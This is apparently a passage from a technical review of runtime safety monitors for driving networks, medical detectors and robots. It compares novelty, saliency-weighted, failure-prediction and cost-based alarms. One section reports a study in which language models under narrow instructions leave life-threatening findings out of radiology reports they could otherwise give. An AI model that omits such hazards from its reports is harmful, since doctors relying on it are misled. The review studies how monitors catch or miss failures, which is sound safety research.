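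Off-road driving provides some direct evidence that alarms catch visible obstructions more often than other hazards. *CUSP* (2026) compared several alarms on 142 events at five sites, allowing each about ten false alarms per hour. The paper's proposed alarm, which estimates when it becomes unsafe to continue, caught 85 events. The two best conventional alarms, one of which combined novelty with the roughness of the ground, caught 26 each. The conventional alarms did best at a site where bushes and tree trunks filled the robot's path. The best of them caught 20 of 50 events there. At three other sites combined, where people steered the robot remotely, the best caught 12 of 81. The sites also differ in other ways, so visibility may not be the only reason for the gap.

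### Whether small means less dangerous

One objection is that small lesions may matter less than large ones, so a detector that finds large lesions first would be finding the most important ones. Three-quarters of the patients in the tumour study had more than 53 cm³ of tumour in total, so many of the small lesions probably lay near a much larger one. A doctor alerted to the large tumour would examine the whole scan anyway. Missing the small lesion could still affect the treatment plan, but the patient wouldn't be told that the scan was clear.

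The hazard-weighted miss rate depends heavily on how hazardous we assume large and small lesions to be. UCCD missed 1 of 307 large lesions and 153 of 165 small ones. If all lesions are equally hazardous, it missed 33% of the hazard. If a large lesion is ten times as hazardous as a small one, the rate falls to 5%. If small lesions are ten times as hazardous, perhaps because doctors can still treat them easily, it rises to 78%. The experiment is good evidence that detection depends on lesion size, but it can't be used to determine which of these weights is right.

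The objection is weaker for multiple sclerosis, where there may be no large lesion to draw attention to the small ones. It is also weaker on the road, where a pedestrian may look small only because they are far away, which is when a warning is most useful.

Finding large lesions is a real success for novelty detectors, because these lesions are hazardous as well as conspicuous. But size and danger may go together in this dataset, so the success doesn't show whether the detector responds to size or to danger.

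### Pairs that separate conspicuity from danger

A fair test has to vary danger and conspicuity separately. Some pairs of images should be equally conspicuous but differ in danger, such as the same pedestrian in the road and on the pavement. Others should be equally dangerous but differ in conspicuity, such as the same pedestrian in the road in a yellow coat and in a grey one.

For each pair, engineers record which image gets the higher score, counting a tie as half. Two idealised detectors would give these results:

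| What the score follows | More dangerous image scores higher | More conspicuous image scores higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only conspicuity | 50% | 100% |
| Only danger | 100% | 50% |

The first column covers the pairs with equal conspicuity, and the second covers the pairs with equal danger. With 400 pairs of each kind, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A detector also needs a useful threshold, so engineers should compare miss rates for the dangerous images at the same false-alarm rate.

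Engineers can control how conspicuous an object is by editing images. They can insert an object into an image of an empty street and add up the squared pixel differences between the two versions. Two edits with the same total are equally conspicuous by this measure. For a likelihood detector, the edits should also change the compressed file size by the same amount, since texture affects the likelihood.

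*ReactBench-AD* (2026) shows that such edits are feasible. It inserts crossing pedestrians, standing pedestrians and cars into driving scenes to test whether driving models react to them. A separate object detector recognised 99.7% of the inserted crossing pedestrians in one set of scenes and 97.5% in another. To turn scenes like these into matched pairs, engineers would have to make a second image for each hazard, with a harmless counterpart in its place. They should edit both images in a pair, because otherwise a novelty detector might respond to traces of the editing software.

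For brain scans, researchers could compare real lesions that match in volume and contrast but differ in location. A lesion in the brainstem, which controls breathing, is usually more dangerous than one of the same size near the front of the brain. Doctors should judge the danger without seeing the detector's scores, so that the scores can't influence their judgment.

For road scenes, the labels must also specify what the car is about to do. A pedestrian standing in the left lane is in great danger if the car is about to enter that lane, but in much less danger if it is about to turn right.

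## Weighting inputs by what the monitored model uses

A driving network that decides when to brake has to respond to a pedestrian in the road, but it can ignore the clouds. A novelty detector can borrow this distinction by giving more weight to errors in the pixels that matter to the monitored model:

score = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

As before, xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the original and rebuilt images. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Plain reconstruction error is the special case in which each of the N pixels has weight 1/N.

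An object that is missing from the reconstruction adds W·c² to this score, where c is its contrast and W is its share of the total weight. The 6×6 object in the earlier example covered 0.9% of a 64×64 image, had a contrast of 0.5 and added 0.0022 to the plain score. If the weights give it a share of 20%, it adds 0.05. Making the whole image brighter by 0.08 still adds 0.0064, whatever the weights are. The object therefore goes from adding about a third as much as the brightness shift to adding about eight times as much. Engineers have to recompute the threshold for the weighted score, because the autoencoder may reconstruct the pixels with the most weight, such as those along lane markings, badly even in normal images.

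### Where the weights come from

The usual source of weights is a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an input influenced a network's output. A simple version uses the gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes with pixel i. If the rebuilt image differs only slightly from the original, the monitored model's output changes by about

f(x) − f(x̂) ≈ Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ).

If the pixel errors are also independent and average zero, the expected square of this change is the sum over pixels of gᵢ² times the expected squared error. A score with weights proportional to gᵢ² therefore estimates how much the reconstruction errors change the model's output.

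Both assumptions fail for a missing pedestrian. Removing a person from the image is a large change, and the errors on a dark coat against a light road all have the same sign. The gradient can also be close to zero where it matters most. If a network is already 99.9% sure that there is a pedestrian, changing one pixel barely affects its output, although deleting the whole pedestrian would change it completely. Engineers can avoid these problems by running the monitored model on both images and comparing f(x) with f(x̂) directly, at the cost of a second run for each frame. (World models raise a similar choice, because engineers can train them to favour the parts of an observation that matter to the task.)

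### Unfamiliar digits

Rausch and colleagues compared outputs in this way on handwritten digits. They first repeated an earlier experiment, in which an autoencoder trained on digits flagged all 100 letters it was tested on and none of 100 digits. Letters look quite different from digits, so the researchers made the task harder by removing every 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and training the autoencoder on 30,000 images of the other seven digits. It then missed 83 of 100 images of the removed digits.

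Rausch and colleagues next narrowed the bottleneck. Their rule is that a monitor for a classifier with n classes should have a bottleneck of between log₂ n and n numbers, which means three to seven numbers for a classifier of seven digits. Cutting the bottleneck from 50 numbers to 7 helped, but a plain classifier without an autoencoder still did better on the unfamiliar digits. The classifier flagged an image if no class had a probability above 99%. It missed 14 of the 100 unfamiliar digits, but it also missed 69 of 100 letters. The autoencoder did better than the classifier on the unfamiliar digits only when they also added layers, so that the network narrowed in steps from 512 numbers to 128 and then 7. This version missed 8 unfamiliar digits and raised false alarms on 8 of 100 familiar ones.

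Finally, they gave both the original and the rebuilt image to the classifier and raised an alarm if the two predictions differed. This caught all the unfamiliar digits and all the letters, but it raised false alarms on 20 of the 100 familiar digits. The comparison probably works because the autoencoder can only produce the digits it was trained on. It might rebuild an unfamiliar 3 as something like an 8. The two share most of their strokes, so the pixel error is small, but the classifier's prediction changes.

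The experiment clearly demonstrates the principle but is weak evidence about safety. With 100 images, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. Rausch and colleagues also found the best layout by trial and error on this task, which may make the results look better than they are. They don't report how many digits the pixel error would have missed at a threshold that also allowed 20% false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from raising more alarms.

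The method also depends on the classifier, because it raises no alarm when the classifier gives an unfamiliar digit and its reconstruction the same wrong label. The comparison caught all 14 of the unfamiliar digits that the classifier had confidently labelled, but 14 images are too few to show that it usually catches such digits.

### Saliency maps in place of images

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, gave the autoencoder a saliency map instead of the camera image. They wanted to exclude details that shouldn't affect steering, such as the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs. The monitored model predicted a steering angle from a picture of the road, and a method called VisualBackProp combined the activity of its layers into a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. To check that the map depended on what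 the network had learned, they trained another copy on random steering angles. The edge of the road stood out only in the map from the network trained on the correct angles.

The autoencoder rebuilds the map itself, so its score measures how unusual the pattern of influence is, which is not quite the same as the weighted error. An obstacle can raise the score only if it affects the steering network and so changes the map.

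Chen and colleagues trained the detector on real road images and tested it on 500 images from a model car's indoor track. They scored the reconstructions with SSIM, which is 1 for a perfect match. SSIM averaged about 0.7 for new road images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged all 500. Both the maps and SSIM contributed to this result, since squared error separated the two sets less well on the maps and worse still on the original images.

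SSIM was especially useful for added noise, which squared error couldn't detect. In one example, a noisy version and a brightened version of the same picture had almost equal squared errors (91.7 and 90.6) but different SSIM values (0.64 and 0.98). The tests show that saliency maps can remove irrelevant detail. They don't show whether the maps keep a distant pedestrian, because neither the change of surroundings nor the noise resembles a small hazard.

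*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested the maps against the monitored model's errors, which is closer to what a safety monitor needs. It trained a second network to predict how far a steering network's angle would be from the correct one. The second network predicted the error better from saliency maps than from raw images and caught more of the errors above five degrees. Training it requires examples with known steering errors, which a novelty detector doesn't need.

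### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

Experiments in one driving simulator allow a more direct comparison. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which scores camera images by plain reconstruction error and averages the scores of recent frames. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. It then sets the threshold at the value that an error drawn from this distribution would exceed with a chosen probability, such as 5%.

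SelfOracle was tested with three steering networks in 72 simulated drives. Most of the drives had rain, snow, fog or changes between day and night, none of which were in the training data. With its best autoencoder and the 5% threshold, SelfOracle raised an alarm before 405 (77%) of the 526 collisions and departures from the road. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the safe stretches in normal conditions and 11.9% in altered conditions. At the 1% threshold, it caught only 56% of the failures.

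Bad weather is an easy test for this detector, because it changes the whole image and also makes the steering networks fail. The score may have reflected the weather more than the approaching failure. SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did shortly before they happened, and Stocco and Calzana suspect this is because the altered tracks looked anomalous nearly all the time.

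*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a later monitor that uses saliency maps of the steering network, which the paper calls attention maps. Each map averages the gradients from 20 noisy copies of an image, since a single gradient can fluctuate sharply. The researchers tried three scores: the average value of the map, the average change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving.

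Neither the average nor the change score, as printed in the paper, depends on where in the image the influence lies. The change score sums signed differences, so it equals the change in the map's average. It would be zero if the influence shifted from the road to the sky while its total stayed the same. These two scores may therefore detect an unsettled network, but they don't give extra weight to particular objects.

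In two-thirds of the 349 failures in their test, a steering network with a deliberate fault, such as wrongly labelled training data, was driving on a familiar sunny track. In one case, the network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds before this happened. SelfOracle's score passed the threshold only once the car was off the track, because the camera had shown a familiar road until then.

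Over all the failures, ThirdEye's change score had a recall of 99% and a precision of 44%, which is the share of alarms that a failure followed. SelfOracle had 86% and 31%. Stocco and colleagues combine precision P and recall R in the F3 score, which puts more emphasis on recall:

F3 = 10PR ÷ (9P + R).

The paper reports an average F3 of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, but the true gap is probably smaller. It lists SelfOracle's F3 for extreme weather as 33%, but the precision of 23% and recall of 87% listed with it would give 68%. Averaging over runs may explain part of this difference. Using 68% instead would raise SelfOracle's overall average to about 69%.

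*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with two estimates of a network's uncertainty. Dropout switches off random units in a steering network and measures how much its output varies. An ensemble measures how much the steering angles vary between copies of the network trained from different random starting values. The table gives percentages averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure.

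| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3, extreme weather | F3, milder weather | F3, faulty networks | F3, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

Here SelfOracle has a higher average than ThirdEye, the reverse of the earlier result. Stocco and colleagues used the 5% threshold for both monitors, whereas Grewal and colleagues tried several and reported each monitor at its best threshold, which was 1% for SelfOracle. They also counted 265 failures instead of 349 and matched the length of the alarm window to each recording's frame rate. The overall ranking therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

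On the faulty networks, ThirdEye does much better than SelfOracle in both comparisons. This is good evidence that information from inside the monitored model helps detect failures that don't come from unfamiliar inputs.

The ensembles did best overall and were also fast. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8, while ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as an ensemble because it had to compute the maps. However, Grewal and colleagues appear to have scored recorded images with newly trained networks that could all drive well. If so, the ensemble succeeded with the faulty networks because its own networks disagreed about the view from a car drifting off course, not because it measured the faulty networks' uncertainty.

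The ensembles' lead may also shrink in systems trained on more data. Grewal and colleagues trained the networks on about 32,000 images of sunny driving, and Li and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement becomes less informative as the training set grows.

A recent successor, *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), monitors the whole driving system. Cheng, Briand and Xie argue that images and signals from a single network give only a partial view of a car with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Errors can build up between modules and cause a crash even if no single input or module looks anomalous.

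Their monitor reads the messages from these modules over a series of frames, including the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. They trained it on simulated drives to estimate the risk of a collision within a fixed time. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its recall in the highway tests was 37.8 percentage points higher than the best competing monitor's, and its median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision. In the city tests, the figures were 29.8 points and 2.8 seconds.

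Cheng and colleagues then used the monitor's mistakes to choose new scenarios for its training. On dangerous situations the monitor had previously missed, this method scored up to 13.2 points higher in F1 (a score that weighs precision and recall equally) than choosing scenarios at random or searching for collisions.

### Hazards that the monitored model ignores

If the weights come from the monitored model and that model ignores a pedestrian, the pedestrian's share of the weight is close to zero, and so is W·c². The pedestrian then barely affects the monitor's score. In the 64×64 example, this makes the monitor worse than a plain average whenever the object has less than 0.9% of the weight. Comparing outputs fails in the same way, because removing something the model ignores leaves its output unchanged. Both methods therefore miss the hazards that the model misses, which are the cases where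 a warning would be most useful.

EvoEye's wider view doesn't fully solve this problem. Its list of obstacles comes from the car's own perception software, so a pedestrian whom that software fails to detect is also missing from the monitor's input. The monitor could still detect indirect signs, such as a pedestrian who appears in the list in some frames but not in others.

A saliency map can miss a hazard even when the monitored model works correctly. The network in the ThirdEye experiments produces only a steering angle. If the right response to a pedestrian is to brake in a straight line, the correct steering angle is the same with or without the pedestrian, so even a perfect steering network could have a saliency map that doesn't show the pedestrian. Engineers who want a map to include hazards should at least compute it for every output that a hazard ought to change, including the brake.

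*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows that networks with a wider task can have the same problem. It gives examples in which a driving network's built-in attention maps put too little weight on important cues, such as the need to look both ways before turning right. The paper does not establish whether the network ignored the cue or the map failed to show its influence, but a monitor that relied on the map would miss the cue in either case.

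Language models can omit a hazard even when they are able to report it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a nodule in the lung and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave each case to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with three instructions. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models reported the life-threatening finding in any case.

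Shin defines the inattentional gap for a case as

gap = R_open − R_task,

where R is 1 if the model reports the hazard and 0 if it doesn't, under the open and the narrow instruction. The average includes only cases with R_open = 1, so it leaves out hazards that the model couldn't report in the first place. The omissions weren't a sign of poor work on the assigned task either. In a repeat of the nodule test, the two OpenAI models completed the work-up in about 90% of cases while leaving out the dangerous finding in about 80%.

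The gap was smaller in 36 written driving scenes with more obvious hazards, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, when asked about the vehicle ahead, but in 8% to 33% when told to report only that vehicle. Shin also found the gap with images. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image when told to count ribs, but it reported the star in 96% of cases when told to describe everything in the picture.

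More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every valid response to the narrow radiology instructions, although many of its answers were empty, which left only 9 cases for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade mentioning other findings. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures don't describe the current ones.

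The strict instruction provides the least convincing evidence, since a model that reports only the nodule is doing what it was told. The nodule work-up is a fairer test because the request doesn't forbid other findings. Shin measured what the models wrote, not which parts of the input influenced them, so the experiment doesn't directly test saliency maps. But a monitor that relied on the OpenAI models' answers to a narrow question would have missed most of these hazards, even though the same models could report them.

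### Weights from an independent model

One reply to this objection is to take the weights from another source. In Shin's experiment, a second model checked the first model's report against the original case for missing critical findings. The first model, GPT-4o mini, had left out all 24 dangerous findings in this test, and the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered all of them. On 24 matched cases without a second dangerous finding, Claude raised 3 false alerts (12%). None contained an invented acute finding, but they would still take up a doctor's time.

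The second model may not have needed to be a different one. GPT-4o mini could report the findings itself when asked an open question, so asking it again might have worked too. A different model is necessary when the monitored model can't detect the hazard under any instruction, as with a driving network that never learned to respond to pedestrians.

For driving, the weights could come from human attention. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) describes a network that predicts where drivers direct their attention in videos of dangerous situations. In some of the paper's example scenes, only certain pedestrians matter to the driving decision. For example, one walking in the same direction as the car doesn't. Such weights could distinguish between two equally conspicuous pedestrians, which plain reconstruction error can't do.

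Human attention also has gaps. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A network trained on people's attention is likely to learn the same gaps.

An independent model can also help if it gives weight to something the monitored model ignores. Let sᵢ be the monitored model's saliency weights and tᵢ the other model's, with each set adding up to 1. Engineers can take the larger of sᵢ and tᵢ at each pixel and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the monitored model gives the 6×6 object no weight and the other model gives it 20%, the object keeps at least 10% of the combined weight, because the larger values add up to at most 2 before rescaling. The object then adds at least 0.025 to the score, about eleven times as much as in the plain average.

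Mixing in some equal weights is simpler but helps less. If half the total weight is spread evenly over the image, an object that the monitored model ignores adds 0.0011 to the score. Even the 0.0022 it adds when all the weight is spread evenly was too little to push a typical image over the threshold.

As with the brain-scan detectors, a second model helps only if it misses different cases. If the monitored model misses 2% of pedestrians and the second misses 5%, both miss 0.1% if the misses are independent, but 2% if the second model misses every pedestrian the first one does. Distant pedestrians are hard for any camera-based model to detect, so the actual rate is probably in between. Models that use different sensors may share fewer misses than two that use the same camera.

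Rausch's group has since moved in this direction. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a monitor compares the objects that a camera network and a LiDAR network detect (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses). It counts only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and it raises an alarm if the networks disagree about one of them. In effect, everything outside the zone has a weight of zero, whether or not either network responds to it.

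In a car park test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, the LiDAR network found no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't determine which network is right. It would also raise no alarm if both networks failed to detect a pedestrian. An independent vision model could instead predict directly which objects the monitored model has missed.

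Aslam and colleagues also kept a separate novelty detector in the system, and their test of it shows why it can't replace the comparison. The detector flagged a person lying in the car's path, and the car stopped. After they retrained the system on the recorded scene, the detector no longer flagged the person or triggered an emergency stop, so the car depended on its ordinary driving software to respond correctly. The tests were demonstrations, with no counts of misses or false alarms, and they did not include the planned switch to a backup perception system that doesn't use AI.

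Even a perfect measure of how much each part of an input influences a driving decision does not measure harm. A good driving network brakes for both a cardboard box and a child, so a monitor that weights errors by their effect on the output may still give the two the same score.

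## Weighting inputs by the harm that may follow

To treat a child differently from a cardboard box, a monitor needs an estimate of the harm that would follow if the system continued. This estimate combines the probability of each kind of harm, given the current input, with its severity. It also determines where to set the alarm threshold, which a novelty score does not.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

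Let p(harm | x) be the probability that harm follows the input x if the system acts as usual. C_miss is the cost of that harm, and C_alarm is the cost of an unnecessary alarm, such as an emergency stop on a clear road. Suppose for now that an alarm always prevents the harm. Staying silent then costs p(harm | x) × C_miss on average. Raising the alarm costs (1 − p(harm | x)) × C_alarm, because the alarm is unnecessary only when no harm would have followed. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

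p(harm | x) > C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + C_miss).

If hitting a child is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. For inputs exactly at this threshold, it raises 1,000 false alarms for every collision it prevents, and the harm from the false alarms equals the harm prevented. If driving over an empty box is only twice as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the threshold is one-third. A 5% chance of a collision therefore justifies stopping for the child but not for the box, even if both look equally unusual and the driving network would brake for both.

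When several harms are possible, the monitor adds up their expected losses. It raises an alarm if the sum of p_k × C_k over all listed harms k exceeds the expected loss from an unnecessary alarm.

Alarms can also come too late. If an alarm prevents the harm in only a fraction e of cases, the threshold becomes C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + e × C_miss). With e = 0.5 and the same costs as before, the threshold doubles to about 0.002. With e = 0 it is 1, so the alarm is never worth raising.

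Bayes' rule shows how this differs from a likelihood monitor:

p(harm | x) = p(x | harm) × P(harm) ÷ p(x).

A likelihood monitor uses only p(x). A low p(x) raises the probability of harm only if the input is less rare among harmful situations than it is overall. New wallpaper is about equally rare in both, so it should barely change the estimate. The formula also contains a ratio of two densities, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density thresholds doesn't apply.

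### Where the costs come from

Carmakers already rate harms under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for hazards that malfunctioning electronics cause. Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
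- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could.

Together the ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A to D. If none is 0, the level depends on their sum, with 7 giving A and 10 giving D. Brakes that fail at motorway speed would plausibly get S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10.

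A monitor can take C_miss from the severity rating, but someone has to turn the rating into a number. The standard ranks S3 above S1 but doesn't specify whether S3 is three times or a thousand times as bad. The threshold doesn't need to be very precise, though. If a miss is actually 300 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 1,000 times, the threshold moves from 0.001 to 0.003, and a monitor's probability estimates may easily be off by more than that.

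Exposure describes how common a situation is in general, whereas p(harm | x) describes the situation the car is in now. Multiplying the two would count rarity twice, so a child running into the road would get a lower score because children rarely do that. Severity changes with the car's speed, since a pedestrian is far more likely to survive a collision at 6 miles per hour than at 40. A monitor should therefore compute severity from the current speed instead of looking it up in a table.

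### Judging monitors by the errors they stop

Predicting whether the monitored model is wrong comes slightly closer to predicting harm than detecting novelty does. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. Engineers can use labelled data to check whether an input is in scope, but "out of distribution" has no definite boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but nothing marked the step at which the photographs left the training distribution.

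They then asked how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would stop. They ran 54 tests, combining each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar ones and using two networks. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that never got this wrong. In most of the 18 tests with new kinds of object, the detector would still have let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It did worse on blurred or brightened images and on images altered to fool the network, where it would also have rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

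Real monitors also ranked differently in novelty tests than in tests of error detection. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. It had clearly the highest recall for errors of the six monitors tested, though that alone doesn't make it the best. Its recall did not stand out in the novelty tests, so an engineer who relied on them could have overlooked it.

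Guérin and colleagues also found an easy improvement. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Engineers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, so the monitor learns to accept these mistakes. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 with almost no change in precision.

Guerin and Delmas continued this work with Dario and colleagues by comparing three kinds of monitor on the software that finds runways in landing images. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the software was designed for. The novelty monitor compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges with those of the training images. The model-scope monitor works like Outside-the-Box and is fitted only to correct detections. The table gives percentages of all images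 in the uncorrupted test set.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flight position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The novelty and model-scope monitors caught almost the same share of errors, but the novelty monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. All errors have equal weight in these figures, so an outline that fits the runway slightly too loosely counts as much as a runway that the software missed.

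### Predicting missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) limits the prediction target to errors that can be fatal. Its monitor, KGFP, predicts whether an object detector has missed at least one person in an image. It does not treat a missed bird or a missed distant vehicle as a failure.

KGFP converts the object detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into one vector of 64 numbers each and measures the angle between them. Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on photographs with labelled people, so that the angle is small when the object detector finds everyone and large when it misses someone. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an input that neither network can represent meaningfully should trigger an alarm by default.

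For each monitor, the table shows the percentage of people in the accepted images that the object detector found. The researchers set every threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and used the same thresholds for the other images.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
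| Classifier on DINO features | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP reached an AUROC of 0.929 at recognising images in which the object detector had missed a person. Three novelty scores computed from the object detector's features reached only 0.525 to 0.543. These photographs resemble the training images, so there was little novelty to detect, yet the object detector missed more than a third of the people in them.

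The comparison favours KGFP, because it was trained on examples of missed people and the novelty scores were not. The classifier on DINO features was trained with the same labels but did only slightly better than the novelty scores, so labels alone don't explain the result. A version of KGFP that replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from combining the two networks' features.

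KGFP's advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for these too, but its results table gives 34.2%. On sketches, one of the novelty scores did better than KGFP (34.1% against 29.5%). The unfamiliar sets also included cartoons and tattoos, so the result for bad weather is more relevant to driving.

KGFP gives the same label to an image with one missed pedestrian in the road and to one with a missed spectator in a crowd, even though the spectator may not be in danger. To apply the expected-harm rule, engineers would also have to estimate the chance that the car hits the missed person.

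### Predicting collisions

Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye, which predicts whether the car will collide within the next three seconds, with a reconstruction-error monitor that learns only from collision-free driving. The comparison is useful because both monitors read the same messages from the car's modules and differ mainly in what they learn to predict.

With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, EvoEye flagged 48.9% of the dangerous frames in the highway tests, compared with 11.1% for the reconstruction monitor. At city intersections, the figures were 64.8% and 23.4%. EvoEye benefits from also using the last five frames, but a single-frame version still did far better than the reconstruction monitor. Further simulated drives improved EvoEye but hardly changed the reconstruction monitor.

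A simple rule based on the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds detected all 99 intersection collisions. But its median warning came 1.1 seconds before the collision, compared with 2.8 seconds for EvoEye. If the car needs two seconds to avoid the collision, most of the rule's alarms have an e near zero.

EvoEye's false alarms are more serious than the 5% rate suggests, because the system produces 20 frames a second. In the highway tests, EvoEye raised at least one alarm in all 25 drives that ended in a collision, but only 37.3% of the drives with an alarm ended in one. About 42 of the 50 safe drives therefore had false alarms, and requiring three alarms in a row reduces this only to about 39. If each alarm caused an emergency stop, the car would be close to unusable. However, many of the safe drives were probably near misses, since the tests used dangerous scenarios.

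### Comparing a robot's costs with a guarantee

A robot often has no model that predicts harm, but it can measure how badly each attempt went. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses these measurements to test whether the robot's surroundings have become harder than those it trained in. The method uses PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") theory to put an upper limit on how much worse a trained policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) can do on new cases from the training distribution than it did in training.

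1. Engineers define a cost between 0 and 1 for each environment. For a robot arm, the cost is 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it fails. For a drone, the cost rises from 0 towards 1 as the drone gets closer to an obstacle.
2. They choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies before using the training data. Training on m environments turns it into a new distribution P, which favours policies with low costs.
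3. They draw one policy from P and keep it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost on the training distribution is no higher than the bound B = (average training cost) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m ÷ (δ/2)³)] ÷ (2m). D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution, so a policy that needed a lot of fitting gets a looser bound.
4. The robot then works in n new environments at an average cost of C. If these were no harder than the training environments, an average this far above B would occur with probability at most exp(−2n(C − B)²). The detector raises an alarm if this value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

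The policy for grasping mugs had a bound of 0.10. If the arm fails on 4 of 10 new objects, the formula gives exp(−2 × 10 × 0.3²) = 0.17, which is too high for an alarm. With 5 failures it gives 0.04, and the detector raises one. With 100 attempts, 23 failures are enough. (The bound itself is puzzling. Farid and colleagues trained on 500 mugs with δ = 0.01, and for those values the printed formula can't give less than 0.14.)

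When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. They also placed mugs over larger and larger areas. In simulation, the detector raised an alarm when the area was 0.4 or 0.5 metres wide, but with the real arm it did so only at 0.5 metres.

The drone tests show the cost-based detector's advantage over novelty detection most clearly. Farid and colleagues changed the arrangement of obstacles in a way that left the drone's expected cost almost unchanged. Across many test sets of ten such environments each, two standard detectors that use the policy network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%. The standard detectors also raised alarms in easier environments, where the drone was safer than in training.

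The standard detectors have two practical advantages over the cost-based detector. They don't need the drone to incur any costs first, and they flagged slightly harder environments more often.

In tests on a real drone, the cost-based detector raised an alarm when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres per second. The drone's depth images don't show wind, so a monitor that relied on them or on the policy's output could not have detected it. However, the detector did not raise an alarm when the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles. After ten flights, its confidence that the environments were harder was at least 81%, but an alarm required 95%.

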